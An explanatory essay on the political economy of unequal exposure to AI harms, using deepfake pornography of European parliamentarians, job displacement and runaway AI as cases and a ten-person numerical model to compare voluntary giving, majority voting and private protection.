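# Unequal exposure to AI harms and the political economy of mitigating them

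## What unequal exposure to a risk means

Some risks threaten everyone about equally, while others fall mainly on a few people who can tell beforehand that they are the likely victims. Political economists study how people's interests shape collective decisions, including how much effort a group will make to reduce a risk and who will pay for it. Both questions are harder to answer when the risk is unequal, because the people who need protection may not be the ones who would have to pay for most of it.

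Artificial intelligence (AI) provides an example of each. Scientists who met in Venice to discuss advanced AI warned that loss of human control over such systems, or malicious use of them, could be catastrophic "for all of humanity" (statement reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). Deepfake pornography, sexual imagery of a real person made with AI and without consent, affects a much narrower group. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and found some link to such material for 138 women and nine men, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. A follow-up on the European Parliament, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), found such links for 46 women and four men among its 720 members. Both counts include leftover search records and pages that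 show a politician's portrait beside a tool for making fakes. Eight members of the European Parliament, all women, appeared in the fake images themselves.

A runaway AI system threatens male and female members of parliament equally, but deepfake pornography poses very little threat to the men. Does this difference lead parliaments, voters and companies to put more effort into preventing runaway AI than deepfake pornography, or less?

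The exposure of a person, group or country to a harm is the loss they would expect from it if nobody did anything more about it. A risk is uniform if everyone's exposure is the same and unequal if exposures differ. Risk specialists often use "exposure" more narrowly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts, separates exposure (how much an organisation or group deals with AI systems or depends on them) from sensitivity (how badly it would suffer if the harm occurred). Exposure as defined here includes both.

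### Why mitigation invites free riding

Mitigation is spending or rules that make a harm less likely or smaller for everyone at risk. Most mitigation is a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that economists use this term for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, and whose benefits can't be withheld from people who don't pay. Streetlights and national defence are standard examples, and measures against climate change are a global one. Private protection shields only the person or country that buys it, as when a politician pays a firm to track down fake images of herself. Shultz and colleagues, by contrast, want legal duties on app stores and payment companies that serve the makers of "nudifier" apps. Such duties would help anyone whose photograph is online.

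Everyone gets the same amount of a public good, but it may be worth a great deal to one person and almost nothing to another. Strict rules on deepfakes, for example, cover everyone in a country, but they are far more useful to a woman in its cabinet than to a retired man with no photographs on the internet. Unequal exposure to a risk means that mitigating it is worth different amounts to different people.

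People are tempted to free ride on public goods, that is, to benefit from them while leaving others to pay. According to *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temptation arises when what each person gets depends mainly on what others give, a contribution costs the giver more than it returns to them, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's. Suppose a radio station costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 to each of two neighbours, Bob and Sally. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same is true of Sally, so the station never opens although both want it.

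Large groups find this harder than small ones. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) developed this point into a general theory. Real people are less calculating than Bob and Sally. Many contribute because they want others to think well of them, or to think well of themselves, though experiments find that this motive weakens as groups grow. Some who would gladly contribute hold back because they hate being exploited.

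*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies the same reasoning to the companies and states that build AI. A developer that tests its systems longer bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit of fewer accidents goes to other people. States have a similar reason to wait for one another. Free riding holds back mitigation even when everyone is equally exposed, so people probably do too little about uniform risks as well as unequal ones.

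### The ways a risk can be unequal

Exposure combines the chance of a loss with its size, and people can differ in either. For AI-made sexual imagery, the two differences run in opposite directions. In a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, 10.2 percent of men and 3.8 percent of women said they had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse, including threats to release images (summarised in Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse*, 2026). Women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. Women's exposure would equal men's if the average harm to an affected woman were about 2.7 times as bad, but the survey gives no figure that shows whether it is. These results contrast strikingly with those for the parliaments, though the two methods measure different things. A survey can count private threats that never reach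 a website, while a web search can find images and pages that the person named may not know about.

Experiments can make exposure unequal by varying either the probability of a loss or its size. *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, by Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, varied the probability. Players in groups of four each began with £10, and each group had to collect a target sum. If the group failed, two of the players had a 50 percent chance of losing whatever they had kept and the other two had a 90 percent chance. A player who kept the full £10 therefore had an exposure of £5 or £9. An earlier experiment by Reindl varied the size of the loss instead.

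Risks also differ in whether people can tell beforehand who is more exposed. Translators can already see that software does much of their work, so their exposure to job loss is known in advance. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down one hospital among thousands, chance determines which patients suffer. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) describes the difference as a lottery with two stages. The first stage gives each person a level of risk, and the second determines who is harmed. Until somebody learns the result of the first stage, everyone appears to face the same risk.

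In Hammitt and Treich's example, a project endangers two people with equal wealth. The danger may fall evenly on both, or entirely on one of them, who then faces twice the risk. Average expected welfare is the same either way, but the total compensation the two would demand for accepting the project differs. Suppose each has wealth of 100 and a 90 percent chance of surviving without the project, and the project adds 10 percentage points of risk on average. By Hammitt and Treich's formula, they would demand 12.5 each if neither knows who bears the danger, and an average of about 14.3 each if both know, because the compensation a person demands rises faster than the risk. A project that brings in 13 per person would therefore pass a cost-benefit test in the first situation and fail it in the second, with the same expected number of deaths.

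For projects that reduce danger, by contrast, people will usually pay less in total the clearer it is who will benefit. This seems to conflict with the common observation that societies spend more freely on victims they can identify. Hammitt and Treich suspect that the explanation is political, and mention sympathy, legal responsibility and the lobbying power of small groups with a lot at stake.

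Exposure may also be unequal between people in one country, between countries, or between generations. When hiring software marks down older applicants, it harms only some of a country's citizens, and a single government can tax or regulate on behalf of everyone involved. No single government can do this when a badly tested medical system does most of its damage in countries that had no part in building it. Blomquist and colleagues describe a wide gap between the countries that develop the most advanced AI and those that mainly use it, and observe that this can leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers.

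The idea of free riding fits less well when one generation harms another. Free riders share an interest in a deal that binds them all, but a generation whose actions mostly harm later ones has no selfish reason to want such a deal. For example, a gradual handover of important decisions to AI systems might harm today's adults little and their grandchildren a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the corresponding point about climate change. Most of the harm from the emissions of today's rich and old falls on younger and future poor people, and the rich and old would not themselves be better off if their whole generation had emitted less.

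Finally, exposure may or may not be linked to wealth and power. Job losses among low-paid clerical workers would fall on people with little of either. Deepfake pornography partly reverses that pattern. Shultz found that, among women in the national parliaments, ministers and party leaders were more exposed than their junior colleagues. If a fault made a popular chatbot give bad advice to rich and poor alike, exposure would not be strongly linked to wealth or power. Measuring exposure in money complicates the comparison, because rich people have more to lose but a poor person may suffer more from a smaller loss.

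The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues generally rated the public as more vulnerable to AI risks than responsible for addressing them. On five-point scales, they put the vulnerability of AI users and the affected public at 4 or 5 for nearly all of 24 risks, and the public's responsibility at 2 or 3 for most. Developers of general-purpose AI got 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks and typically 3 or 4 for vulnerability. These ratings are opinions from a panel that may worry about AI more than most specialists do, and 79 percent of its members came from Europe or North America. But this kind of division is common. In aviation, for example, passengers are most at risk from an unsafe aircraft, while engineers and regulators are the people who can make it safe.

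### Ten people and one harm

A small numerical example makes it possible to vary exposure and hold everything else still. Ten people face a harm, and their exposures add up to 100. Write d_i for the exposure of person i and G for the total that the ten spend on mitigation. After that spending, person i loses

d_i / (1 + G).

With no spending, person i's loss is d_i. The first unit of spending halves everyone's loss, and each later unit reduces it by less. Mitigation is a public good, so its effect depends only on total spending G, regardless of who pays. In the uniform case, every d_i is 10. In the unequal case, one person has an exposure of 91 and the other nine have 1 each.

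The efficient level of spending is the one that makes the group's total cost, spending plus remaining losses, as small as possible. That cost is

G + 100 / (1 + G),

and the individual exposures have dropped out of it, since only their sum appears. Setting the derivative, 1 − 100 / (1 + G)², to zero gives (1 + G)² = 100, so G = 9. The remaining losses are then 10 and the total cost is 19. Spending only 4 would bring the total to 24, and so would spending 19.

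| | Uniform case | Unequal case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 for each of ten people | 91 for one person, 1 for each of nine |
| Loss left when G = 9 | 1 each | 9.1 for one person, 0.1 for each of nine |
| Spending plus losses, whole group | 19 | 19 |

This reflects a rule that Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom 1993) states it this way: the amounts that each person would give up for a little more of a public good must add up to the cost of the extra amount. When G is 9, a little more spending saves person i about d_i / 100 per unit spent. Each of the ten people saves 0.1 in the uniform case, while in the unequal case one person saves 0.91 and the other nine save 0.01 each. The savings add up to 1 in both cases, which is what the unit costs.

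So the best amount of mitigation is the same in both cases, and any difference in what the ten spend must come from how they decide. This result depends on the example's simplifications. Bergstrom's rule assumes that taxes do not distort people's choices, and the total of 19 rests on the assumption that a unit of loss is equally bad whoever suffers it. If losing 91 would ruin someone in a way that ten separate losses of 10 would not, the group has reason to spend more in the unequal case. The example also leaves out private protection and spillover, meaning harm that passes from one group to another, as an infection does.

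This also covers the two-stage lottery. Before the ten draw lots to find out which of them will have an exposure of 91, each expects to lose 10 and the risk is uniform. It becomes unequal when they draw.

The efficient total also doesn't determine who pays. Suppose the ten people share the 9 units equally, at 0.9 each. In the uniform case, each person's cost, including their contribution, falls from 10 to 1.9. In the unequal case, the exposed person's cost falls from 91 to 10, but each of the others pays 0.9 to cut their loss from 1 to 0.1, so their cost stays at 1. No one would volunteer to raise the total from 8.9 to 9, because this costs the giver 0.1 and saves even the most exposed person only about 0.09. Voluntary giving therefore stops short of 9 in both cases, and a majority vote might not reach 9 either.

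Researchers still disagree about how people respond to unequal exposure. Malthouse and colleagues knew of only two earlier experiments that had isolated unequal vulnerability, and their results conflicted on whether it makes a group more likely to fail. There are three main views on how unequal exposure affects action against a risk. One is that it produces more action, because somebody has enough at stake to act without waiting for the rest. Another is that it produces less, because most people have too little at stake to support spending on mitigation. The third is that it can do either, depending on how much wealth and influence the exposed people have and on whether the harm stays with them.

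## The case that unequal exposure produces more action

The argument that unequal exposure produces more action starts from cases in which one person has enough at stake to act without waiting for anyone else. If Bob and Sally's radio station had been worth 180 to Sally, more than the 150 needed to set it up, she would have built it herself and Bob would have listened for free.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) calls a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay its whole cost rather than go without. A "latent" group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes, and it does nothing unless somebody can reward the members who help or punish those who don't. In an "intermediate" group, nobody would pay the whole cost alone, but members can see what the others are doing and may or may not cooperate.

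A group can be privileged because it is small or because one member cares much more than the rest. One of Olson's examples is a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Suppose the campaign costs 10 and would save the owners 100 between them. Anyone who owns more than a tenth of the property by value would gain from paying for all of it. No one in a group of ten owners with identical cottages owns that much, but if one of the ten has a large estate instead, the campaign goes ahead.

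Olson concluded that a group with unequal stakes is more likely to provide itself with a public good than an otherwise identical group with equal stakes, and that it comes closer to providing the best amount. The drawback is what he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Once the most interested member has bought as much as they want, the others already have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they add nothing. Olson thought this might help explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

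### Ten people who decide separately

The example of the ten people shows how large this effect can be. Suppose nobody can tax anyone, and each person chooses their own contribution, g_i, to make their own total cost as small as possible. That cost is

g_i + d_i / (1 + G).

One more unit costs the giver 1 and saves them d_i / (1 + G)². Person i therefore wants total spending to rise until (1 + G)² = d_i, which means

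G = √d_i − 1.

The first column of the table shows different ways of dividing a total exposure of 100. In the unequal case, the person with an exposure of 91 wants total giving of 8.54 and contributes all of it, while the other nine want none. In the uniform case, everyone wants total giving of 2.16, so giving stops there.

| Who is exposed | Total spending | Spending plus remaining losses |
|---|---|---|
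| 100 people with 1 each | 0 | 100 |
| Ten people with 10 each (the uniform case) | 2.16 | 33.8 |
| Two people with 46 each, eight with 1 | 5.78 | 20.5 |
| One person with 91, nine with 1 (the unequal case) | 8.54 | 19.0 |

The efficient amount is 9 in every row, with a total cost of 19. When one person has nearly all the exposure, voluntary giving almost reaches the efficient amount, but that person bears a cost of 18.1, counting both spending and remaining losses, while each of the others bears 0.1.

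Olson thought that the exposed person could rarely get others to help by threatening to stop paying, because the person who makes such a threat has the most to lose. Here, carrying out the threat would raise the exposed person's cost from 18.1 to 91, and everyone else's only from 0.1 to 1.

By Olson's definition, the ten people in the uniform case are also a privileged group, because any one of them would rather pay 2.16 alone than face a loss of 10. But the one who pays bears a total cost of 5.32 and the others only 3.16, so each has a reason to hold back and hope that somebody else pays. Olson admitted that a privileged group could fail in this way, though he doubted that its members would keep making the same mistake for ever. In the unequal case, the exposed person has no reason to hold back, because nobody else can be expected to pay.

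Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, also found that when two people have preferences of this kind, whoever values the good more pays for all of it. He showed that the total can fall if one of them moves first. Suppose one of the ten people has an exposure of 60, another has 32 and the rest have 1 each. If all choose at once, the person with 60 pays 6.75. If that person can commit beforehand to paying nothing, the person with 32 will pay 4.66 instead, and the person with 60 will be better off. Highly exposed people may therefore hold back when somebody else's exposure is close to their own, but a person whose exposure is far above everyone else's would be worse off refusing.

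### When the exposed person cannot pay

Varian assumes that nobody runs out of money. Suppose instead that the person with an exposure of 91 has only 2 to spend. The others still give nothing, because another unit of spending would then save each of them only 0.11. Total spending is 2, which is less than in the uniform case, and remaining losses are 33.3, of which the exposed person bears 30.3. A limit of 2 per person would make no difference in the uniform case, since ten people could still raise 2.16 between them. So unequal exposure loses its advantage if the exposed person is too poor, although in this example they would have to be unable to spend even a fortieth of what they stand to lose.

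Other people sometimes have a selfish reason to lend or give such a person money. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review research on voluntary giving, including a proof by Cornes and Sandler that moving income from people who don't contribute to people who do can leave everyone better off. If the exposed person has only 1 to spend, the other nine each lose 0.5. If each of them gives 0.11, total spending rises to 2 and each one's loss falls to 0.44, including the gift. But each of the nine would do better still by keeping the 0.11 while the other eight pay, so the helpers have a free-rider problem too.

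Redistributing income among people who already contribute has no such effect. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, proved that it leaves total contributions unchanged, even if the donors have different tastes. If a government takes 100 from one donor and gives it to another, the first cuts their gift by 100 and the second raises theirs by 100, so both consume exactly what they did before. Economists call this neutrality. Each donor spends on private goods until a little more would be worth as much to them as a little more of the public good, so their private consumption depends only on prices and the total supply of the public good. When Warr added up all the donors' budgets, individual incomes dropped out and only their sum remained.

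The result holds only if people fund a single public good voluntarily, everyone whose income changes already gives to it, and nobody loses more than they were giving. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) extended Warr's result and showed that larger transfers change who gives, and therefore the total given. The conditions may be hard to meet in a large population. Faias and colleagues cite Andreoni's proof that only the richest give when there are many potential contributors, so most transfers would involve somebody who gives nothing. In the laboratory experiment described in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, redistributing income within groups did not change the groups' total giving, although individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts.

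Neutrality is about who has the money, but the distribution of exposure still matters. In the example, moving exposure from nine people to one raises spending from 2.16 to 8.54 without moving any money. Neutrality suggests that giving money to exposed people will raise mitigation only if they are short of it. Someone with an exposure of 91 and plenty of money already spends the 8.54 they want to, and would keep any extra.

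A richer victim might even spend less. *Collective Risk Control And Group Security* (Ihori and McGuire, 2006) models countries that can each spend money to make a shared disaster, such as a war, less likely. Neutrality still holds in the model, but if people worry less about a given loss as they grow richer, a group's spending on safety can fall as its wealth or membership increases.

### Small groups and lawmaking

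Few victims can reduce a risk just by spending money on it directly. Most have to persuade a government to act, which means paying for lobbyists, lawsuits and campaigns. A new law is a public good for the people it protects, so Olson's reasoning applies again. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had already used the same reasoning to explain why governments protect industries from foreign competition. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, the winner will fight hard for it and the losers will hardly resist.

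Small groups are also easier to organise. Olson pointed out that somebody has to find the members, get them to agree on who contributes what, and run any organisation they set up. All of this has to happen before the group gets any benefit, and it takes more work in a larger group. A group that has already organised for another purpose avoids most of this work.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson based a theory of regulation on the same contrast in the 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*. He asked whether a policy's benefits go to a few people or are spread across many, and asked the same about its costs. According to Contemporary Thinkers' guide to the book, he had sent students to find out how government agencies set and enforce rules because he thought economists were wrong to explain regulation mainly as the work of the regulated industries.

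| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | River and harbour projects |
| A few | A different few | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications rules |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a tax loophole |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A state pension for everyone |

All the examples except the pension come from Stanford GSB's teaching notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001). In client politics the beneficiaries usually win, because nobody else has enough at stake to object. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest for reformers, because the many people who would benefit have little reason to follow the issue, while the few who would pay have strong reason to fight it. Success usually depends on a politician, journalist or campaigner who takes up the public's cause. The political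 scientist Melnick gives clean air as a classic example, since each citizen gains only a little while a relatively small number of companies bear heavy costs.

In Wilson's terms, a law against an unequal risk has concentrated benefits, and a law against a uniform risk has diffuse ones. Unequal exposure therefore gives a law active supporters, though they may still lose, because the companies that would have to pay may be just as well organised. The balance can also change as a law expands. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that Wilson's scheme classifies changes in policy, so an expansion can fall into a different category from the original law. A rule against deepfakes of election candidates would have a few strongly interested beneficiaries, but extending it to everyone with a photograph online would add millions of people who each have a little to gain.

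### Why larger groups sometimes do better

In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray observe that rulers would not try to divide their opponents if small groups with a lot at stake always had the advantage. In their model, several groups compete over a government decision, and a group's chance of winning depends on its members' combined effort. Whether a larger group beats a smaller one depends on how quickly the burden of effort grows for each person. If the burden grows at least as fast as the square of the effort, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, even if the winners have to divide a fixed prize. If it grows more slowly, a larger group can still win, provided that enough of the prize is a public good for its members.

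A rich company can borrow another million at about the same rate as the last one, but a volunteer's tenth hour of campaigning in a week is much harder to find than the first. Extra money is similarly hard to find for a poor person who can't borrow. Esteban and Ray therefore expect small, narrow lobbies in disputes among the well-off, such as those over tax cuts, and large ones in disputes over welfare or job training.

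The same consideration changes the example of the ten people. So far, each unit has cost the giver 1. Suppose instead that giving an amount g costs g²/2, so that each unit costs more than the last. Costs can rise this way when people give their time, since one desperate campaigner has only 24 hours in a day, while ten moderately worried people have 240 between them. Person i now gives d_i / (1 + G)². Adding up the ten contributions gives G = 100 / (1 + G)², so total spending is G = 4 in both the uniform and the unequal case. If the cost rises faster still, as g³/3, total spending is higher in the uniform case, at 5.1 compared with 3.8.

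This seriously limits Olson's argument, because people often fight harms with their own time. This limit applies less to groups with a member rich enough to pay for everything, a case Esteban and Ray deliberately left out of their model.

Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007), in *Wealth inequality and collective action*, reached a more mixed conclusion about inequality itself. Their example is farmers who own different amounts of land and share an irrigation system. A farmer with more land has more reason to maintain the channels, but in their model doubling someone's land at most doubles the work they want to do. Inequality among the farmers who do the maintenance therefore lowers the total amount of work or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Inequality between those who maintain the system and those who don't can help, because it gives more land to the people who do the work. The village's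 total output, minus the cost of the work, can be highest when holdings are equal within each group but larger for the farmers who do the maintenance.

Their model is about wealth, though they note that the same variable could stand for a person's tastes, and so perhaps for exposure. The effect they found differs from Olson's because he was thinking of pure public goods, for which only the person with the largest stake contributes. In many of the cases Bardhan and colleagues consider, people get some extra benefit from their own contributions, so several of them contribute. The field studies they cite had mixed results. Inequality went with worse results in 132 community infrastructure projects in northern Pakistan and with less cooperation over water in parts of India and Mexico, but Robert Wade found that local elites played an important part in running irrigation in South Indian villages.

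### What to expect for AI harms

If this view is right, mitigation should come earliest for AI harms whose victims are few, know they are victims, and can either pay for a campaign or already belong to an organisation that can run one. A bank that has to refund customers cheated by cloned voices is in much the same position as the person with an exposure of 91, and so is a famous singer whose voice is easy to copy. Deepfake pornography of members of parliament also fits well, since the victims are identifiable and are themselves lawmakers. Some identifiable victims of AI have won new laws, and in some laboratory experiments groups have cooperated better when their members faced unequal losses.

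Olson's remark about existing organisations helps distinguish harms that otherwise look alike. Film actors and newspaper journalists often have unions that can bargain over AI without first recruiting members. Job applicants whom a hiring program marks down for their age don't know one another, and most will never learn why they were turned down. They are a latent group, even though their combined losses may be larger than the actors'. The millions of people who get slightly bad medical advice from a chatbot are also a latent group, like the hundred people in the table with an exposure of 1, none of whom gives anything.

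It is less obvious how much people would do about a catastrophe that threatens everyone. The comparisons above hold total exposure at 100, so spreading it evenly makes each person's share small. A disaster that could kill everyone would expose each person to a large loss, depending on how likely they think it is. If all ten people had an exposure of 91, each would want total spending of 8.54, the same as when only one person had that exposure. But the efficient amount would then be 29, because there would be ten people to protect. So a uniform risk can produce as much action as an unequal one and still leave a much larger gap between actual and efficient spending.

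## The case that unequal exposure produces less action

When everyone decides separately, the person with an exposure of 91 pays for mitigation and the other nine benefit. But governments pay for most large mitigation efforts out of taxes, and in a democracy those nine people have nine of the ten votes. Some economists and political scientists therefore expect unequal exposure to produce less action. They argue that a majority with little exposure will vote for little mitigation, and that people who can afford private protection will buy it and stop supporting public measures. Even people who want mitigation may disagree about whether the rich or the exposed should pay for it.

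### Ten people who vote

Suppose the ten people choose their total spending by majority vote and split the bill equally. Person i now pays a tenth of G, and bears a total cost of

G / 10 + d_i / (1 + G).

One more unit of spending costs each person 0.1 and saves person i d_i / (1 + G)². Person i therefore wants spending to rise until (1 + G)² = 10 d_i, which means

G = √(10 d_i) − 1.

In the uniform case, everyone has an exposure of 10 and votes to spend 9, the efficient amount. In the unequal case, the exposed person wants to spend 29.2 and the other nine want to spend 2.16, so those nine vote against any proposal above or below 2.16. The decisive voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend, is one of the nine.

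| How the ten decide | Spending in the uniform case | Spending in the unequal case |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives separately | 2.16 | 8.54 |
| Majority vote with equal taxes | 9 | 2.16 |
| Efficient amount | 9 | 9 |

So voting reverses the result of voluntary giving. In the unequal case, it leaves the exposed person with a cost of 29.0, compared with 18.1 when they pay for everything themselves. The exposed person's own proposal would also be wasteful, because they would be spending mostly other people's money. Spending 29.2 would bring the group's total cost to 32.5, not much less than the 33.8 under the majority's choice.

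*The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (Bowen, 1943) is an early analysis of votes like this one. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* gives Bowen's main result: with equal taxes, a majority vote is efficient if the values people place on the public good are spread symmetrically. Unequal exposure therefore doesn't always distort the vote. If three people have an exposure of 2, four have 10 and three have 18, the total is still 100 and the vote still chooses 9. If nine people have an exposure of 11 and one has 1, the majority chooses 9.5, which is slightly too much. Voters spend too little when a few people have far more exposure than the rest, which puts the average well above the decisive voter's exposure.

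A gap between the average and the decisive voter has the opposite effect on redistribution. In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981), the size of government depends on how average income compares with the decisive voter's income. A few very rich people raise the average, which gives the decisive voter a reason to vote for higher taxes. A few very exposed people also raise average exposure, but the decisive voter gains nothing from that.

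The exposed person could also add their own money to what the voters provide, which would raise the total to 8.54 again. The other nine would expect this and vote for no tax. Epple and Romano (2003), in *Collective Choice and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, found that a majority always favours allowing private contributions, even though this can reduce the total. Here it raises the total. The voting argument is therefore strongest when the exposed person has little money, or when only a law can reduce the harm. A woman who appears in deepfakes can pay a firm to find them, but she can't ban nudifier apps herself.

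What voters know about their own exposure also matters. If the ten people vote before they draw lots to find out who will have an exposure of 91, each expects to lose 10 and votes for 9. If they vote after the draw, they choose 2.16. In *The Data Revolution and the Transformation of Social Protection*, Iversen and Rehm (2021) think that something like this draw is now taking place in the welfare state. Most scholars have assumed that private insurers know too little about individuals' risks to replace social insurance, but Iversen and Rehm argue that data about health, employment and credit are making this assumption untenable. A person who learns that their risk is low has less reason to pay into a common fund, and an insurer has more reason to offer them a cheap private policy.

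### Leaving for private protection

The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of departure "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and complaining. Parents who dislike a public school can press it to improve or move their children to a private one. If the parents who would complain most leave, the school has less reason to improve, and its officials may welcome the drop in complaints.

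As Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010) explain in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker used "self-protection" for effort that makes a loss less likely, such as fitting a burglar alarm, and "self-insurance" for effort that makes it smaller, such as buying a safe. Both are private protection if they help only the buyer, but the paper points out that lighthouses and police patrols do the same things for a whole community. In its model, people who can buy market insurance provide less of such public goods, whether they contribute voluntarily or a government chooses the efficient amount. Some of this reduction is harmless, since insured people have less to fear from a loss. But everyone in the model has the same wealth, so it doesn't show what happens to people who can't afford private protection.

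The uniform case, in which everyone has an exposure of 10, can show this. A shield costs 1.5 and removes its owner's risk completely. Seven of the ten people can afford one, and the other three have only 1 each to spend. People first decide whether to buy shields, then vote on public spending funded by equal taxes.

If nobody buys a shield, voters choose 9, and each person pays 0.9 in tax and loses 1, for a total of 1.9. If only one person bought a shield, they would still pay the tax, and their total would rise to 2.4.

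If all seven buy shields, they are fully protected and vote for zero public spending. The other three must fund mitigation themselves. Each wants a total of 2.16, as in voluntary giving, so each pays 0.72 and loses 3.16. If one of the seven gave up their shield, the other six would still outvote the remaining four, and that person would lose 3.7 instead of 1.5.

| | Nobody buys a shield | Seven people buy shields |
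|---|---|---|
| Spending on mitigation | 9 | 2.16, all from the other three |
| Cost to each of the seven | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Cost to each of the other three | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Cost to the whole group | 19 | 22.1 |

Both outcomes are stable at any shield price between 1 and 3.7, because no one can do better by changing only their own choice. At a price of 2.5, the seven would also be better off with the public programme, but none of them could bring it back by giving up a shield. At 1.5, they gain by leaving the programme together, so a party that promised to abolish it could win their votes. The cheapest solution at that price would be to buy shields for all ten people, for a total of 15, but the seven have no selfish reason to pay for the other three.

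Private protection has made a uniform risk unequal here, because seven people now have no exposure and three still have 10. Something similar could happen if cheap clinics replaced doctors with an unreliable chatbot. Patients who could pay to see a doctor would have little reason to care how strictly the government regulated the chatbot. Nobody sells protection against losing control of AI systems, so this argument does not imply that support for preventing that loss would erode in the same way.

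### Evidence that people leave

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, gave each member of a group of four 100 points. Members kept their leftover points if the group put 160 into a shared pool, or if they put enough into a private pool of their own. An equal share of the shared solution was 40 points. When the private solution also cost 40, 99 percent of members solved the problem alone, which wasted nothing. When it cost 80, 80 percent solved it together. At prices in between, groups wasted points because they usually kept to private solutions until these cost about 1.7 times as much as sharing. In a second experiment, members could fine one another. This made shared solutions more common but left the groups poorer, because contributors fined members who had gone private, who then fined them back.

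*Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when some members can afford private solutions more easily than others. In 25 groups, two members received 120 units per round and two received 60, while in another 25 groups everyone received 90. The public solution cost 180. When there was no private solution, 78 percent of groups paid for the public one, and unequal wealth made no significant difference. Cooperation declined as private solutions became cheaper. Richer members often gave nothing to the public pool, while poorer members devoted more of their money to it than anyone else and were the most likely to lose everything. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse et al., 2026) also found that players with more money contributed proportionally less to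 public solutions.

Busemeyer and Iversen (2020), in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives*, argue that private alternatives weaken support for public social insurance, particularly among people with middle and high incomes. These alternatives have spread in almost all countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. It is hard to show whether private alternatives came before the weaker support, though, because people also turn to private services when public ones are poor.

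Private alternatives also make voting harder to predict. Before buying anything, each of the seven people in the example would bear 1.5 if public spending were 0, 2.0 if it were 5 and 1.9 if it were 9. They would rather have no programme or a good one than a mediocre one, so their preferences do not fall steadily as spending moves away from one preferred level. *Ends against the middle* (Epple and Romano, 1996) studies voters with such preferences. In one case, rich people who use private services join poor people who want lower taxes in opposing a middle class that wants better public services. *Opting out of publicly provided services* (Glomm and Ravikumar) identifies conditions under which a majority would still settle on one tax rate.

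The effect of private protection on support for public protection depends on whether it replaces public protection or adds to it. Epple and Romano showed in *Public Provision of Private Goods* (1996) that a majority prefers public provision with private additions to a purely public or purely private system, and that total spending is also higher under the mixed system. Someone who hires a guard but still relies on the police has a reason to vote for a good police force, which they would not have if their private protection were complete.

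### Disagreement about who should pay

People can also want mitigation but fail to agree on how to share its cost. Suppose the person with an exposure of 91 has only 2 to spend, and one of the other nine is rich. The ten could split the cost equally, in proportion to exposure, or in proportion to wealth.

If the ten people split the bill equally, the majority votes to spend only 2.16. If they divide it by exposure, all ten vote to spend 9, because each person's share of the cost matches their share of the benefit. But the exposed person would owe 8.19, which they don't have, and many people would think it unfair to charge a victim for nearly all of the protection. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* describes a more general scheme, in which taxes depend on income and other observable characteristics so that a majority chooses an efficient amount. If they divide the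 bill by wealth, the rich person pays most of the 9 to reduce their own loss from 1 to 0.1, and has good reason to resist. In the uniform case, if the ten people also have equal wealth, each owes 0.9 under every rule, so they have no reason to disagree about which one to use.

The experiment by Gross and colleagues suggests that such arguments do not always prevent cooperation. Groups with unequal wealth cooperated as well as equal groups when they had no private solution. When private solutions were available but fairly expensive, equal groups learned over time to use the public one, while unequal groups did not. Players could also vote to let an outsider decide for them. Fifty-one percent of poorer members and 37 percent of richer ones supported this, and only 30 percent of the votes held produced a majority in favor. The outsiders would have chosen public solutions more often and narrowed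 the gap between rich and poor. Agreement therefore seems harder when richer members have a private alternative, because they lose less if cooperation fails.

Disputes over who pays can also change a policy's purpose. *The political economy of mitigation and adaptation* (Habla and Roeder, 2017) presents a model in which voters use climate policy partly to redistribute money, so they don't choose the efficient amount of mitigation.

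### What AI experts think about vulnerability and responsibility

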